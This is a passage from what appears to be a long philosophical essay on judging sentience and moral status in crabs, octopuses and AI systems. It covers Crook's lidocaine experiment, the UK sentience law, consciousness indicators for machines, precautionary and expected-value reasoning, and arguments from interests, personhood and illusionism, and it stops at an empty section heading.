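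The evidence that octopuses value an anaesthetic comes from a single experiment, which the biologist Robyn Crook published in 2021. She put pygmy octopuses in a three-chambered apparatus and noted which chamber each preferred. She then injected eight in one arm with dilute acetic acid and seven with salt water, and confined each animal to its preferred chamber. Afterwards the octopuses injected with acid avoided that chamber, and the others did not. When Crook gave injured octopuses lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, they came to prefer the chamber where they had felt its effects. Lidocaine had no such effect on uninjured octopuses, so the injured ones were not simply attracted to the drug. A reflex would not explain these results, because the octopuses chose a place according to what had happened to them there.

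Counting markers in this way gives each one the same weight, although the reviewers think that valuing a painkiller is compelling evidence by itself and that an animal without feelings could easily have nociceptors. They chose not to assign numerical weights because these would be partly arbitrary, and they call their scheme a rule of thumb. Counting also works best if the markers are independent. In a foreword to the report, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wonders whether some markers, such as the two that involve painkillers, tend to occur together. Crook's experiment contributes to several of the octopus's grades, so a flaw in it would weaken more than one.

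Some of the grades also rest on indirect evidence. Nobody has conclusively recorded nociceptor activity in a decapod. When researchers put acid and alkali on crayfish antennae, the nerves showed no consistent response. The reviewers are still highly confident that decapods have nociceptors, because insects and many other animals have them and because crabs and lobsters produce proteins that, in other species, are involved in detecting harm.

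A higher grade means better evidence of sentience, not more intense feeling. Octopuses may or may not feel more pain than lobsters, but scientists have studied them much more. This is one reason Birch and colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods, including nautiluses and penaeid shrimps. Legislators already protect every mammal, although much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. The reviewers also thought that a law covering crabs but not lobsters would confuse people, which is a sensible point about legislation but not evidence that penaeid shrimps are sentient.

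### The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022

The UK government agreed on 19 November 2021 to extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to cephalopods and decapods, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021). The Bill became law on 28 April 2022, according to the Act's *Explanatory Notes* (2022). Section 5 of the Act defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod and any decapod, and allows the Secretary of State to add other invertebrates.

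The animal welfare minister, Lord Goldsmith, described the evidence more confidently than the reviewers had. In a statement that appears in a journal notice of the *Review*, he said it was "now clear" that crustaceans and molluscs can feel pain. Birch and colleagues had graded the evidence separately for each group and had not reviewed most molluscs, such as snails and mussels.

The Act itself does little to protect a crab in a kitchen. It sets up an Animal Sentience Committee to examine whether the government has given due consideration to the effects of new policies on animal welfare (Universities Federation for Animal Welfare, *The UK has recognised Animal Sentience in Law*, 2022). Birch and colleagues had also wanted both groups to come under the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which protects vertebrates in people's care. They found that a large decapod may take more than two minutes to die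 in boiling water, and recommended a ban on boiling decapods alive without effective stunning wherever a more humane method is available.

The law has been slow to follow these recommendations. In December 2023 the UK Centre for Animal Law (A-LAW) was still asking, in *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates*, whether the 2006 Act should cover sentient invertebrates. In February 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee wrote a letter about the different definitions of "animal" in British law. According to Dods Political Intelligence's *Does Parliament know what an animal is?*, the law on scientific procedures still excludes decapods, and the slaughter regulations exclude both groups. But Birch and colleagues read the slaughter regulations as requiring humane killing even for animals they do not otherwise protect. On either reading, the regulations give cooks little guidance on which methods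 of killing a crab count as humane.

### Indicators for artificial systems

The eight markers are much less useful for machines. A computer has no nociceptors and is not affected by anaesthetics, while even a fairly simple machine can meet the behavioural markers. Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) gives weight to an experiment in which hermit crabs traded off the strength of an electric shock against the quality of their shells. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board, yet few people would say that the program feels anything. The trade-off is better evidence of sentience in the crab, because the crab also has a brain and shares distant ancestors with animals that we already believe to be sentient.

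A machine's statements about itself don't settle the matter either. Birch and colleagues consider people's reports of their feelings the best evidence of sentience in other human beings. But engineers train a language model on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about feelings, so the model can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. The gaming problem can therefore arise even when nobody intends to deceive. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that Chalmers considered four possible signs of consciousness in language models and judged that none was yet strong evidence: their claims to be conscious, the impression they make on some users, their skill in conversation and their fairly general intelligence.

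Researchers have therefore turned to how the systems work internally. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues worked out what processing several scientific theories of consciousness require, and turned these requirements into properties to look for in a machine. According to global workspace theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" makes it available to many specialised parts of the mind at once, so an investigator can check whether a system has such a workspace. Recurrent processing theory requires that later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones, and higher-order theories require that a system represent its own mental states.

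*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that Butlin and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness and concluded that no AI system in 2023 was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. Later systems would need to be examined separately.

The method originally rested on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Butlin and colleagues adopted this as a working hypothesis because it makes the question one that researchers can investigate. That is a good reason to explore the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true. Some biological theories hold that consciousness depends on properties of living tissue, in which case a computer could have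 all 14 indicators and no experiences. (Illusionists would deny that any test could find phenomenal consciousness, since they think there is none.)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that computational functionalism is true, and a 40 per cent chance that global workspace theory is correct if functionalism is true. If engineers then show that a machine has a complete workspace, that person should be 20 per cent confident, on the basis of this theory, that the machine is conscious. Inspecting the machine more carefully won't raise the figure, because the remaining doubt is about the theories. Crabs, unlike the machine, have living nervous tissue, so a biological theory doesn't rule them out from the start.

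Butlin, Long and a larger group set out the method more formally in a later paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (online 2025, journal issue 2026), and argue that it can also accommodate theories other than computational functionalism. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), they recommend using the indicators to adjust credences, or degrees of belief. Finding an indicator should then make an investigator somewhat more confident that a system is conscious, but no number of indicators serves as a pass mark.

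The debate since then has mostly been about what else an assessment needs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* extends the indicators to theories on which consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, on whether it is an organism, or on what it is made of. *We Built a Mirror* objects that the indicators show only that a system has structures that may produce consciousness, not whether there is a subject to have the experiences or where that subject begins and ends. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) addresses what people should do about the results. It sorts these and other indicators into five dimensions relevant to welfare, and uses thresholds and degrees on those dimensions to determine what obligations people have.

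The 14 indicators are also limited as evidence of sentience, because they concern consciousness in general. A machine might have all of them and still be like Chalmers's Vulcan, which has experiences but never feels joy or suffering. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions a 2024 catalogue by Campero of computational indicators specifically for experiences that feel good or bad. The evidence about octopuses bears more directly on sentience, because Crook's experiment tested whether they would seek relief.

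### What a test's errors mean

Any test based on markers or indicators will make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on what the test is used for. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 kinds of being are sentient. A marker test correctly classifies 90 per cent of the sentient kinds as sentient and 80 per cent of the rest as not sentient.

| | Sentient | Not sentient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
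| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Cleared | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A flagged kind is probably not sentient, even though the test detects 90 per cent of sentient kinds. Only 90 of the 270 flagged kinds are sentient, or one in three, because the test wrongly flags a fifth of the non-sentient kinds, which are nine times as numerous as the sentient ones. Of the 730 cleared kinds, only 10 are sentient, or one in 73.

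A government that protects every flagged kind would protect 90 of the 100 sentient kinds, along with 180 that feel nothing. This may be reasonable when protection imposes little burden. Suppose the burden of protecting a kind is the same whether or not it is sentient, and protection prevents suffering only if it is. Since one in three flagged kinds is sentient, protecting flagged kinds is worthwhile on average if protecting a sentient kind prevents suffering more than three times as bad as the burden. Stunning crabs before boiling them could easily meet that condition, while closing a fishery that a town depends on might not.

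If the government uses the test to exclude kinds from protection, it will be right about 720 of the 730 cleared kinds (99%), but declaring every kind non-sentient without any test would already be right about 900 in 1,000 (90%). The ten mistakes are all sentient kinds left unprotected, and a single kind may contain billions of individuals. By the same calculation as before, protecting a cleared kind is still worthwhile if the suffering this would prevent, should the kind be sentient, is more than 73 times as bad as the cost. A negative result is therefore a better reason to leave out expensive protections than to let people treat the kind however they like.

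These proportions depend on how common sentience is. If 500 of the 1,000 kinds were sentient, the same test would flag 550, of which 450 would be sentient, and one in nine of the kinds it cleared would also be sentient. Two biologists can therefore agree about the test and its result but disagree about a particular animal, because they began with different views about how common sentience is. Nobody knows the test's real error rates either, because there is no independent way to tell which animals are sentient.

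The missed kinds are also unlikely to be a random sample. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Birch points out that intelligent animals have more ways to show their sentience, and that an octopus's behaviour is much richer than a snail's. A test that relies on behaviour will tend to miss animals that can do little. The 2021 review reduces this risk by distinguishing animals whose sentience is unknown from those whose sentience is unlikely. In the constructed example, every kind is either flagged or cleared, so a barely studied shrimp would probably be cleared.

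### Precaution and expected value

There are two approaches to acting on uncertain evidence of sentience. Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, favours the precautionary one for basic protections. Birch has developed it in the most detail. In *The Edge of Sentience* he calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. In his view, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. He counts crabs, octopuses and all adult insects as candidates, but spiders, insect larvae and penaeid shrimps only as priorities for investigation.

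Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, argues that decision makers have often been too sure that a being felt nothing, and have ignored serious risks as a result. His book opens with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly assumed she was unconscious and kept her on a breathing tube for months without sedation. Birch wants panels of citizens to decide whether a precaution is proportionate by asking if it is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies.

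The expected-value approach multiplies how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, as Chan does when he weights interests by the probability of sentience. It would also have supported sedating Bainbridge, because sedation had few drawbacks and her suffering was terrible. The two approaches may give different answers in a case like one that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe, where someone can give up 10 units to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing 500. The expected loss is only 5 units, so the expected-value approach favours taking the risk. A strict precautionary rule may still favour giving up the 10 units, because the worst outcome is so bad. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it unclear whether Birch intends his rule to be strict in this sense.

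Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's most serious objection to precaution is that it doesn't determine which mistake to avoid. If fish may feel pain when caught, caution on behalf of the fish supports a ban, but caution on behalf of the people who fish for a living supports waiting for better evidence. Birch answers that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do terrible harm, whereas the harms of unnecessary protection are often less serious and easier to control. They reply that whether this is true overall depends on how often each mistake occurs and how bad it is, which depends on the science in dispute.

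So Birch's proposal depends mostly on what "proportionate" means, and he leaves that to panels of people, who will probably favour human interests. This objection doesn't count much against stunning crabs, where the cost is small and the possible suffering severe. It is much stronger against expensive measures, where people most need guidance.

Expected value calculations give a definite measure of what is proportionate, but the results can be hard to accept. There are about 10 billion billion insects. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that insects are sentient and that each, if sentient, has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. Multiplying these figures gives insects as much total weight as a trillion humans, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. The philosopher Jeff Sebo uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the result that a large enough population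 of insects could take priority over humans. He accepts it in principle, but offers practical reasons for continuing to look after ourselves, such as our limited knowledge of how to make insects' lives go well. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong are divided about whether to accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid the conclusion for bacteria but not for insects, since a 10 per cent chance of sentience isn't very small. A better reply is that the conclusion also depends on adding tiny amounts of welfare across vast numbers of individuals. Someone can reject that assumption and still give a crab's pain less weight when the crab is less likely to feel any.

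Both approaches need graded evidence rather than certainty, which fits Dung's view that uncertainty about who is sentient is no reason to abandon sentience as the criterion. For precaution, a rough ranking and a threshold may be enough, along with some knowledge of what harms the being. The 2021 review provides these for crabs by grading the evidence and comparing ways of killing them. The 14 indicators provide less for machines, because an engineer who learns that a machine may be conscious still doesn't know what would hurt it. Expected-value calculations also need a probability of sentience and an estimate of how intense the being's feelings could be. Converting five markers out of eight into a probability requires further assumptions, and none of the eight measures how much a crab would suffer when boiled.

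## The demand for an ethical justification

Grading the evidence that crabs feel pain is useful only if feeling pain is relevant to moral status, and biology can't establish that it is. Anyone who proposes sentience, rationality, or life as the ground of moral status needs to give an ethical reason why that property should make the difference, and showing that the criterion gives correct verdicts doesn't provide one.

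Suppose that sentience is the ground of moral status, and that biologists discover a protein that every sentient animal has and nothing else does. We could then correctly identify every being on Earth with moral status by testing for the protein, and a blood test would be quick. But the protein would not be what makes it wrong to kick a dog. If a vet removed the protein from a dog and its feelings stayed the same, kicking it would be as bad as before. Injecting the protein into a cabbage would not give us any obligations to the cabbage, because it still wouldn't feel anything.

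The protein would still make a good criterion, because a criterion can be justified indirectly, by a ground that it tracks, while a ground has to be justifiable directly. In *Moral Status*, DeGrazia and Millum suspect that any justification for species membership is also indirect. If being human matters, they argue, that must be because of some characteristic of human beings, such as rationality or moral agency. But then the characteristic itself matters, not the species, and some humans lack even the potential for it.

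Every justification stops somewhere. When asked why suffering is bad for the one who suffers, most people can only point to what they notice when they are in pain. Still, a justification should connect the proposed property to a moral principle that people already have reason to accept, and it isn't enough to say that the property includes all the beings we wanted to include.

### The argument from interests

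The most common justification of sentience has three premises.

1. A being has moral status only if it has interests.
2. A being has interests only if things can go well or badly from its own point of view.
3. Only sentient beings have such a point of view.
4. So only sentient beings have moral status.

The first premise is one of DeGrazia's three conditions for moral status. The second explains why a car doesn't meet that condition. If the engine seizes, that is bad for the owner, but the car has no point of view from which it is bad. The third premise connects having a point of view with feeling.

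This shows at most that moral status requires sentience. To show that sentience is also enough, DeGrazia and Millum argue that any sentient being has at least an interest in not suffering, and they say they can find no compelling reason to disregard any being's interests. They imagine someone beating a wild bird to death for no reason. Nobody owns the bird, and nobody else will ever find out. The act is still wrong, and they think the only adequate explanation is that it wrongs the bird. This is a strong case that birds have moral status, but it doesn't show whether people could also wrong something that feels nothing.

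The third premise also has a gap. DeGrazia and Millum say that only conscious beings have a point of view, and then conclude that only sentient beings have interests. But Chalmers's Vulcan is conscious without being sentient. DeGrazia and Millum's account of desire fills the gap, because it holds that only beings with feelings can want anything. On this account, a Vulcan would want nothing and so have nothing at stake.

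### Whether plants have interests

The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster agreed in 1978 that moral status goes with having interests, but he denied that interests require a point of view. According to *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value*, he reasoned that ethics is centrally about doing good and avoiding harm, so we need to know which beings have a good of their own. A tree seems to have one, since it needs light and water and drought harms it. A gardener can know this without wondering what the tree feels. Goodpaster concluded that being alive is enough for moral status.

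Sentience probably evolved because it helps organisms avoid threats to their lives, which also suggested to him that it serves something more important than itself. This argument is weak, because a thing's evolutionary function doesn't settle its value. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents spread their genes, but it doesn't follow that the genes matter more than the children.

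In *Plants in Ethics*, Kallhoff (2022) offers a more recent defence of plants that doesn't depend on that point. Kallhoff rejects the "kinship thesis" that only beings akin to persons belong to the moral universe, and starts instead from what is distinctive about plants. They react against stress and have strategies for reaching a favourable overall condition, which Kallhoff calls flourishing.

Sentientists usually reply that if needing water gives a tree interests, needing oil gives a car interests too. Defenders of plants answer that the car needs oil only to do what people want from it, whereas the tree has ends of its own. Paul Taylor based an ethics of nature on this idea. He called each organism a "teleological centre of life", meaning that its activities are directed towards its own good. But some machines might have ends in a similar sense. Basl (2014), in *Machines as moral patients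 we shouldn't care about (yet)*, considers "teleo interests", which a thing without any psychology can have because it is directed at ends. He thinks these are the most plausible interests for a mindless thing, and argues that even if the machines of the time had them, nobody needed to take them into account.

DeGrazia and Millum can't easily say the same about trees, since they hold that nobody is justified in disregarding a being's interests. They have to deny that trees have interests, and whether they can depends on what "interest" means. In a broad sense, a being has an interest in whatever is good for it. The first premise is hard to dispute in this sense, but the second looks false, because water is good for trees. In a narrow sense, a being has an interest only in what is good from its own point of view. This makes the second premise true by definition, but the first needs an argument,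 because Goodpaster can say that a gardener waters the tree for the tree's sake.

Sentientists' best argument may come from our own case. Suppose you learn that you will become permanently unconscious tomorrow, and that your body will then be either well or poorly nourished. You may care which happens, for your family's sake or out of a sense of dignity, but it is hard to see what you would gain from being well nourished. If you would gain nothing, the health of a living body isn't enough to make things go well for anyone. Goodpaster could still object that you are judging the body's good by what a conscious person wants, which is the standard he rejects.

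### Desires without feelings

Another objection is that interests require some kind of mind but not feeling. Some people are born unable to feel pain. Someone who stamps on such a man's foot for fun doesn't hurt him, but still wrongs him by interfering with his body against his will. It also seems wrong to take pornographic photographs of a patient in a vegetative state, even though the patient will never know. Some philosophers conclude that moral status depends on having interests, and that sentience is only one way to have them. A self-aware machine with desires about its own future would then have moral status even if it could not suffer, because people could thwart those desires.

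Sentientists can accept that a harm need not be felt, as when friends betray somebody who never finds out, but these examples don't show that a being incapable of any feeling can be harmed. The man who feels no pain can still be angry or humiliated, and the patient once had feelings and wishes. To test the stronger claim, we would have to imagine the man unable to feel anything, including anger or humiliation, and DeGrazia and Millum would then deny that he has desires.

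Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, gives reasons for thinking that this reply does more than define "desire" differently from Kammerer, who defines it by its function and not by feeling. One reason draws on the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't enjoy it or think that any good will come of it. In some sense he desires that radios be on, but it is hard to believe that a neighbour who switches one off has harmed him.

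Quinn thought the man lacks a belief that his action is good in some way, while others think he lacks feeling. Mogensen holds that either would make sense of his behaviour, but that feeling is what matters for welfare. People sometimes do what they think they ought to do although nothing about it appeals to them, and we would say they are acting against their own interests. That would be hard to explain if getting whatever one aimed at were a benefit. This supports the sentientist's claim that a machine without feelings loses no welfare when people frustrate its aims, but leaves open whether they might wrong it in some other way.

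### Achievement and knowledge

Welfare may not depend entirely on feeling. In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, van der Deijl-Kloeg describes the "problem of positive goods". Most theories of welfare imply that some goods, such as knowledge, achievement and success, do not require consciousness. A computer seems to know things, and a program can beat the best human Go player, which would be a considerable achievement for a person. If these goods benefit whoever has them, a being without feelings could have welfare and therefore interests.

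A sentientist can deny that these things are good for anyone in themselves. Hedonists do, because they think only pleasure is good for a person and only displeasure is bad. But the justification of sentience as a criterion then depends on hedonism or a similar theory, and people who reject that theory have no reason to accept it.

Another reply is that a being without feelings can't have the goods in question. Achievement requires effort, and perhaps only a being that can find things unpleasant can make an effort. Knowledge requires belief, and a machine might have only degrees of confidence rather than full beliefs. Mogensen suggests both possibilities, but he only needs to claim that some rational agents might lack these goods. A sentientist has to show that every being without feelings lacks them, and a machine without feelings that held full beliefs would be a counterexample.

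The most promising reply is a general requirement that whatever is good for someone must resonate with them, meaning that it can't leave them entirely cold. Mogensen illustrates this with an example adapted from Dale Dorsey. Stan, a lawyer, thrives in the city but sincerely believes that life in a small town near his family would be best for him. His beliefs are coherent, and he knows what such a town is like. Yet whenever he visits one, he becomes glum and struggles to get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him. If goods have to resonate, and resonance is a matter of feeling, then nothing is good for a being that can't feel.

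Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar, in *Artificial Persons*, object that resonance could instead be a fit between a good and an agent's own values and projects, and a being without feelings might have those. They also think the requirement appeals to us because we dislike philosophers telling people what is good for them. If so, using it to tell a machine that its chosen goals can't be good for it would be perverse. But this complaint works only if the machine already has a standpoint that deserves deference. A thermostat has no such standpoint, so denying that it has a good isn't patronising. The Stan example shows only that feelings matter to the welfare of someone who, like Stan, has them.

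### Why every sentient being would count

Even if only sentient beings can have moral status, we still need to explain why all of them do. Van der Deijl-Kloeg, who calls any conscious being "sentient", argues that two of the usual explanations leave out beings that clearly matter.

According to the first, a sentient being matters because its consciousness is valuable to it. He imagines Constanze, whose illness leaves her conscious but unable to enjoy anything. A constant slight discomfort cancels out any value that being conscious has in itself, so her experiences have a total value of zero. If doctors could easily restore her ability to enjoy things, they would clearly wrong her by refusing, even though her present consciousness isn't valuable to her.

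The second explanation appeals to a being's capacity for welfare. But capacities can be more or less remote. A tree can grow leaves now, while an acorn can only after many years. If moral status requires an immediate capacity for good or bad experiences, Constanze does not qualify. If a remote capacity is enough, a frozen embryo that has never been conscious qualifies, and sentientism is false. A sentientist could count only capacities that depend on a being's own constitution, such as those Constanze retains if the relevant parts of her brain are intact. The sentientist would still have to explain why only those capacities count.

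Van der Deijl-Kloeg therefore proposes that a sentient being matters because it has a level of welfare. Constanze has a level of zero, just as a town can have a temperature of 0°C, whereas a stone has no level at all. But it is hard to say which beings have a level. Shelly Kagan imagines a creature whose only experience is an occasional sensation of blue, and suspects that this may not be enough for moral status. If the creature's welfare is zero, it has the same kind of claim as Constanze. If it has no level of welfare, consciousness alone isn't enough, and we need to know what Constanze has that the creature lacks.

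### Treating like cases alike

Defenders of sentience often also argue from consistency, using Aristotle's principle that we should treat like cases alike. Most people think that a human being's pain gives others a reason not to cause it. If a crab can feel the same kind of pain, anyone who ignores the crab's pain must point to a relevant difference between the crab and the human. Having a shell doesn't seem relevant, nor does being made of silicon. Some philosophers have concluded that a sentient machine would have moral status, while denying that the machines of the early 2020s were sentient.

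The principle of treating like cases alike doesn't determine which likenesses count. If crabs feel pain, a crab resembles the person cooking it in that respect, but it resembles a plastic toy crab in shape. Someone who gives weight only to human pain also treats like cases alike if being human is the likeness that matters. To show that it isn't, we need a reason to think some other property matters more, which the argument from interests is supposed to provide.

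Once people agree on some judgments, consistency can rule out bad excuses for unequal treatment. A physicist's toothache doesn't count for more than her gardener's just because she is more intelligent, so it would be odd to ignore a crab's pain because the crab is unintelligent. This conclusion is limited to pain, because whether a trait is relevant depends on the treatment being justified. Intelligence is relevant to university admissions, and the capacity for pain doesn't entitle a crab to vote. DeGrazia and Millum similarly hold that comparable interests count equally, whoever has them, although a person usually has more interests at stake than a simple animal does.

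The same principle is a problem for anyone who grants that unconscious beings have interests but counts only the interests of conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this resembles prejudice, since the same setback would matter in one being and not in another. The worry is justified if consciousness is irrelevant to whether a setback matters, but the two sides disagree about whether it is irrelevant.

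### The justification from personhood

A rival tradition, best represented by Kant, starts from the capacities of persons to reason, choose what to live for and hold themselves to principles. Mogensen explains why these capacities might matter morally by drawing on Quinn's distinction between the morality of humanity, which concerns promoting welfare, and the morality of respect, which concerns the authority of rational agents over their own lives. Suppose you secretly add a little meat to your vegan housemate's lentil stew because you are worried about her health. She may benefit and never notice, but you have still wronged her. This is so whether she avoids meat for her own good or out of concern for animals, because either way you have overridden her authority to decide.

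Mogensen infers that we could wrong a rational, self-governing agent that had no feelings and therefore, in his view, no welfare. This contradicts the first premise of the argument from interests, at least if interests are a matter of welfare. He also draws support from the ethics of killing. Killing someone old or depressed seems no less wrong than killing someone young and happy, except perhaps in extreme cases, although the victims lose very different amounts of welfare. Respect for persons explains this better than concern for what they lose.

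But the housemate, like all the human victims in these examples, has feelings. The examples show that respect differs from concern for welfare, but not that respect would still be due without the capacity for feeling, because that capacity may be a condition for anyone's authority to count.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar address that possibility using John Rawls's political conception of the person, which they adopt. On this conception, someone is a full and equal member of society, in questions of political justice, if and only if they have two "moral powers". One is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth living for. They argue that neither power requires sentience. They don't think present AI systems have these powers, and they expect a system would acquire them only if its designers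 set out to build them in.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine machines that work alongside humans, follow the rules, and help produce the society's wealth. When the wealth is divided, the humans say the machines will get nothing because they have no experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that no one could offer this as a fair term of cooperation, and that the humans would have to explain what experience adds to the capacities the machines have already shown. A sentientist will answer that a refusal can be unfair only to a being that already matters morally, so the objection assumes the moral status it is meant to establish.

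Their other argument, which doesn't depend on cooperation, relies on the principle that a ground should befit the importance of what it grounds. Full membership of society is a weighty status, so something weighty should ground it. Suppose that a machine has both moral powers but no experiences, and that an upgrade then gives it the faint sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. If persons must be sentient, the upgrade turns something with no more standing than a chair into an equal citizen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find this wildly disproportionate. Requiring a human degree of sentience would avoid this result, but then a machine that had the moral powers and fell just below the threshold would have no claims of justice at all, even if its joys and sufferings were real.

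The principle is plausible for a ground as a whole, but doubtful for each of its parts. A single word of consent can turn a trespass into a visit, because every other requirement for a visit is already met. A sentientist can likewise treat sentience as the last condition that a being with the moral powers has to meet. It is less clear what the shrimp's faint feeling would contribute. According to the argument from interests, feeling gives a being a stake in what happens, but a dim sensation unconnected with the machine's projects wouldn't make the machine care whether they succeed.

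The justification from personhood supports the two moral powers as a ground of full moral status, but it gives no reason to deny crabs a lesser status. Sentience may be enough for that, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that their argument makes no claim about whether sentience is enough to make a being a moral patient. If personhood were required for any moral status, beating the wild bird would not wrong it. The justification does threaten one half of sentientism, the claim that only sentient beings matter. That claim is false if a person without feelings is possible and has full moral status.

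Someone who accepts the principle about fitting grounds can still avoid this conclusion by treating personhood as an addition to sentience, as DeGrazia and Millum do. They give every sentient being moral status, and give persons additional rights because persons understand their lives as continuing stories. This gives the greater status a weightier ground, as the principle requires. The choice between their view and *Artificial Persons* therefore depends on whether a being without feelings could have claims of its own.

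The two justifications also support different obligations. Mogensen points out that a person who needs money for food has a claim on our help, whereas a person who wants the same amount for a church does not, even if the church matters more to him than eating. Welfare seems to have a special role in our duty to help others. An agent with autonomy but no welfare could therefore demand that we not interfere with its projects, but would have a much weaker claim to our help with them.

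An autonomous agent might still have to be conscious. Mogensen considers people with blindsight, who can often guess correctly what is in a part of their visual field where they experience nothing, but who don't seem justified in believing their guesses. If perception justifies beliefs only through conscious experience, an agent without consciousness could hardly form rational beliefs about its surroundings, and so could hardly govern itself. But the reason to respect a conscious machine would still be that it governs itself, and such a machine might never feel pleasure or pain.

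## Whether the value of conscious experience can be justified if the mind is material

The usual justification of sentience as a criterion ultimately rests on what people notice in their own pain, and Kammerer thinks this basis is much less secure than it seems. The mind is probably entirely material, but pain doesn't seem material to the person who feels it. He and Dung use "sentience" in the wide sense that includes Vulcans, so their dispute also covers conscious beings that feel no pleasure or pain.

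### Materialism and illusionism

Materialism about the mind, or physicalism, is the view that minds are nothing more than ordinary material processes organised in complicated ways. Kammerer doesn't argue for it. He thinks its success in explaining the mind is reason enough to accept it, and he invites readers who disagree to treat his conclusions as what would follow if materialism were true.

Pain is hard to reconcile with materialism. Someone with a toothache seems to know the pain directly, as something simple with its own quality rather than as many neurons firing. Reductive materialists hold that the pain is real and is identical with, or consists in, some material process, such as the broadcasting of information through a global workspace. They therefore have to admit that pain differs from how it seems, which philosophers call weak illusionism. Strong illusionists hold that nothing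 has the special qualities that experiences seem to have, so phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist. On their view, people mistake ordinary brain states, called "quasi-phenomenal" states, for phenomenal ones.

Some illusionists argue that people know their own experiences less well than they think. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (2024) retells an example from Daniel Dennett about a man who no longer enjoys his morning coffee. Perhaps the coffee tastes the same to him and his preferences have changed, or perhaps the taste has changed. If he knew the quality of his experience directly and infallibly, he should be able to tell which. Dennett thinks the man could not tell from the experience itself.

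Kammerer prefers strong illusionism, but he suspects that it differs from weak illusionism mostly in wording, since both accept the same brain states and disagree about whether to call them conscious. If phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, it can't give a crab moral status. But a strong illusionist could say that the quasi-phenomenal state matters instead, so Kammerer needs arguments that also count against basing moral status on a real brain state. He offers two, one from indeterminacy and one from justification.

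### The argument from indeterminacy

The argument from indeterminacy draws on work by David Papineau, Peter Carruthers and Birch (2022).

1. People's introspective picture of consciousness is partly false, so "consciousness" can't refer to whatever fits the picture, because nothing does.
2. The word must therefore refer to whatever physical property is in fact present when people judge that they are having an experience.
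3. In humans, more than one such property is present, and these properties come apart in other animals and in machines.
4. No fact determines which of them the word refers to, so in many cases there is no fact about whether a being is conscious.
5. Moral status can't be indeterminate in so many cases.
6. So consciousness can't be what marks off the beings with a special moral status.

Suppose that global workspace theory is correct. When a woman sees a blue sky, information about it becomes available throughout her mind. This is a functional property because it consists in what the process does. Certain neurons in her neocortex also fire, which is a neural property. In humans the two always occur together. A crab has no neocortex, but it might make information widely available in a similar way. Such a crab would be conscious if "conscious" refers to the functional property, but not if it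 refers to the neural one. A machine with a workspace would raise the same problem.

Birch explains the difficulty with an example from Carruthers. A woman often remarks that a place is "that sort of neighbourhood". Where she lives, the places she means are all prosperous and have few guns. In another country, some prosperous areas have many guns. To find out whether these are "that sort of neighbourhood", we could drive her around and listen to what she says. We can't run a similar test for conscious experience in crabs, because no person can try out a crab's mental states from the inside. Carruthers thinks there isn't even a fact about what someone would say if they could.

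The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested that a word refers to the property that explains why people's inferences with it succeed. Suppose a woman correctly predicts that someone will soon pick up the litter in "that sort of neighbourhood". If the neighbourhood's prosperity explains why she is right, then she is talking about prosperity. Birch doubts that this helps settle which property "consciousness" refers to. For example, people are more likely to remember what they consciously saw. Psychologists could explain this by the functional property and neuroscientists by the neural one, and the two explanations would complement each other.

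The problem would remain even if biologists knew everything about the crab's nervous system and behaviour. Since there would be nothing left to discover, calling the crab conscious would be a decision about how to use a word. Kammerer finds it unacceptable for moral status to depend on such a decision. It does seem odd that the cook could gain a reason to spare the crab because people had agreed on a definition.

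Birch states the ethical consequence more cautiously. He assumes only that a conscious being's interests deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly without consciousness, and he leaves open whether the second being matters too. It may then be indeterminate whether the interests of birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses deserve the higher priority. He looks for ways to live with this result and finds them all troubling. If we gave a crab's interests an intermediate weight as a compromise, no fact about the crab would determine how large that weight should be.

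### Whether the indeterminacy is widespread

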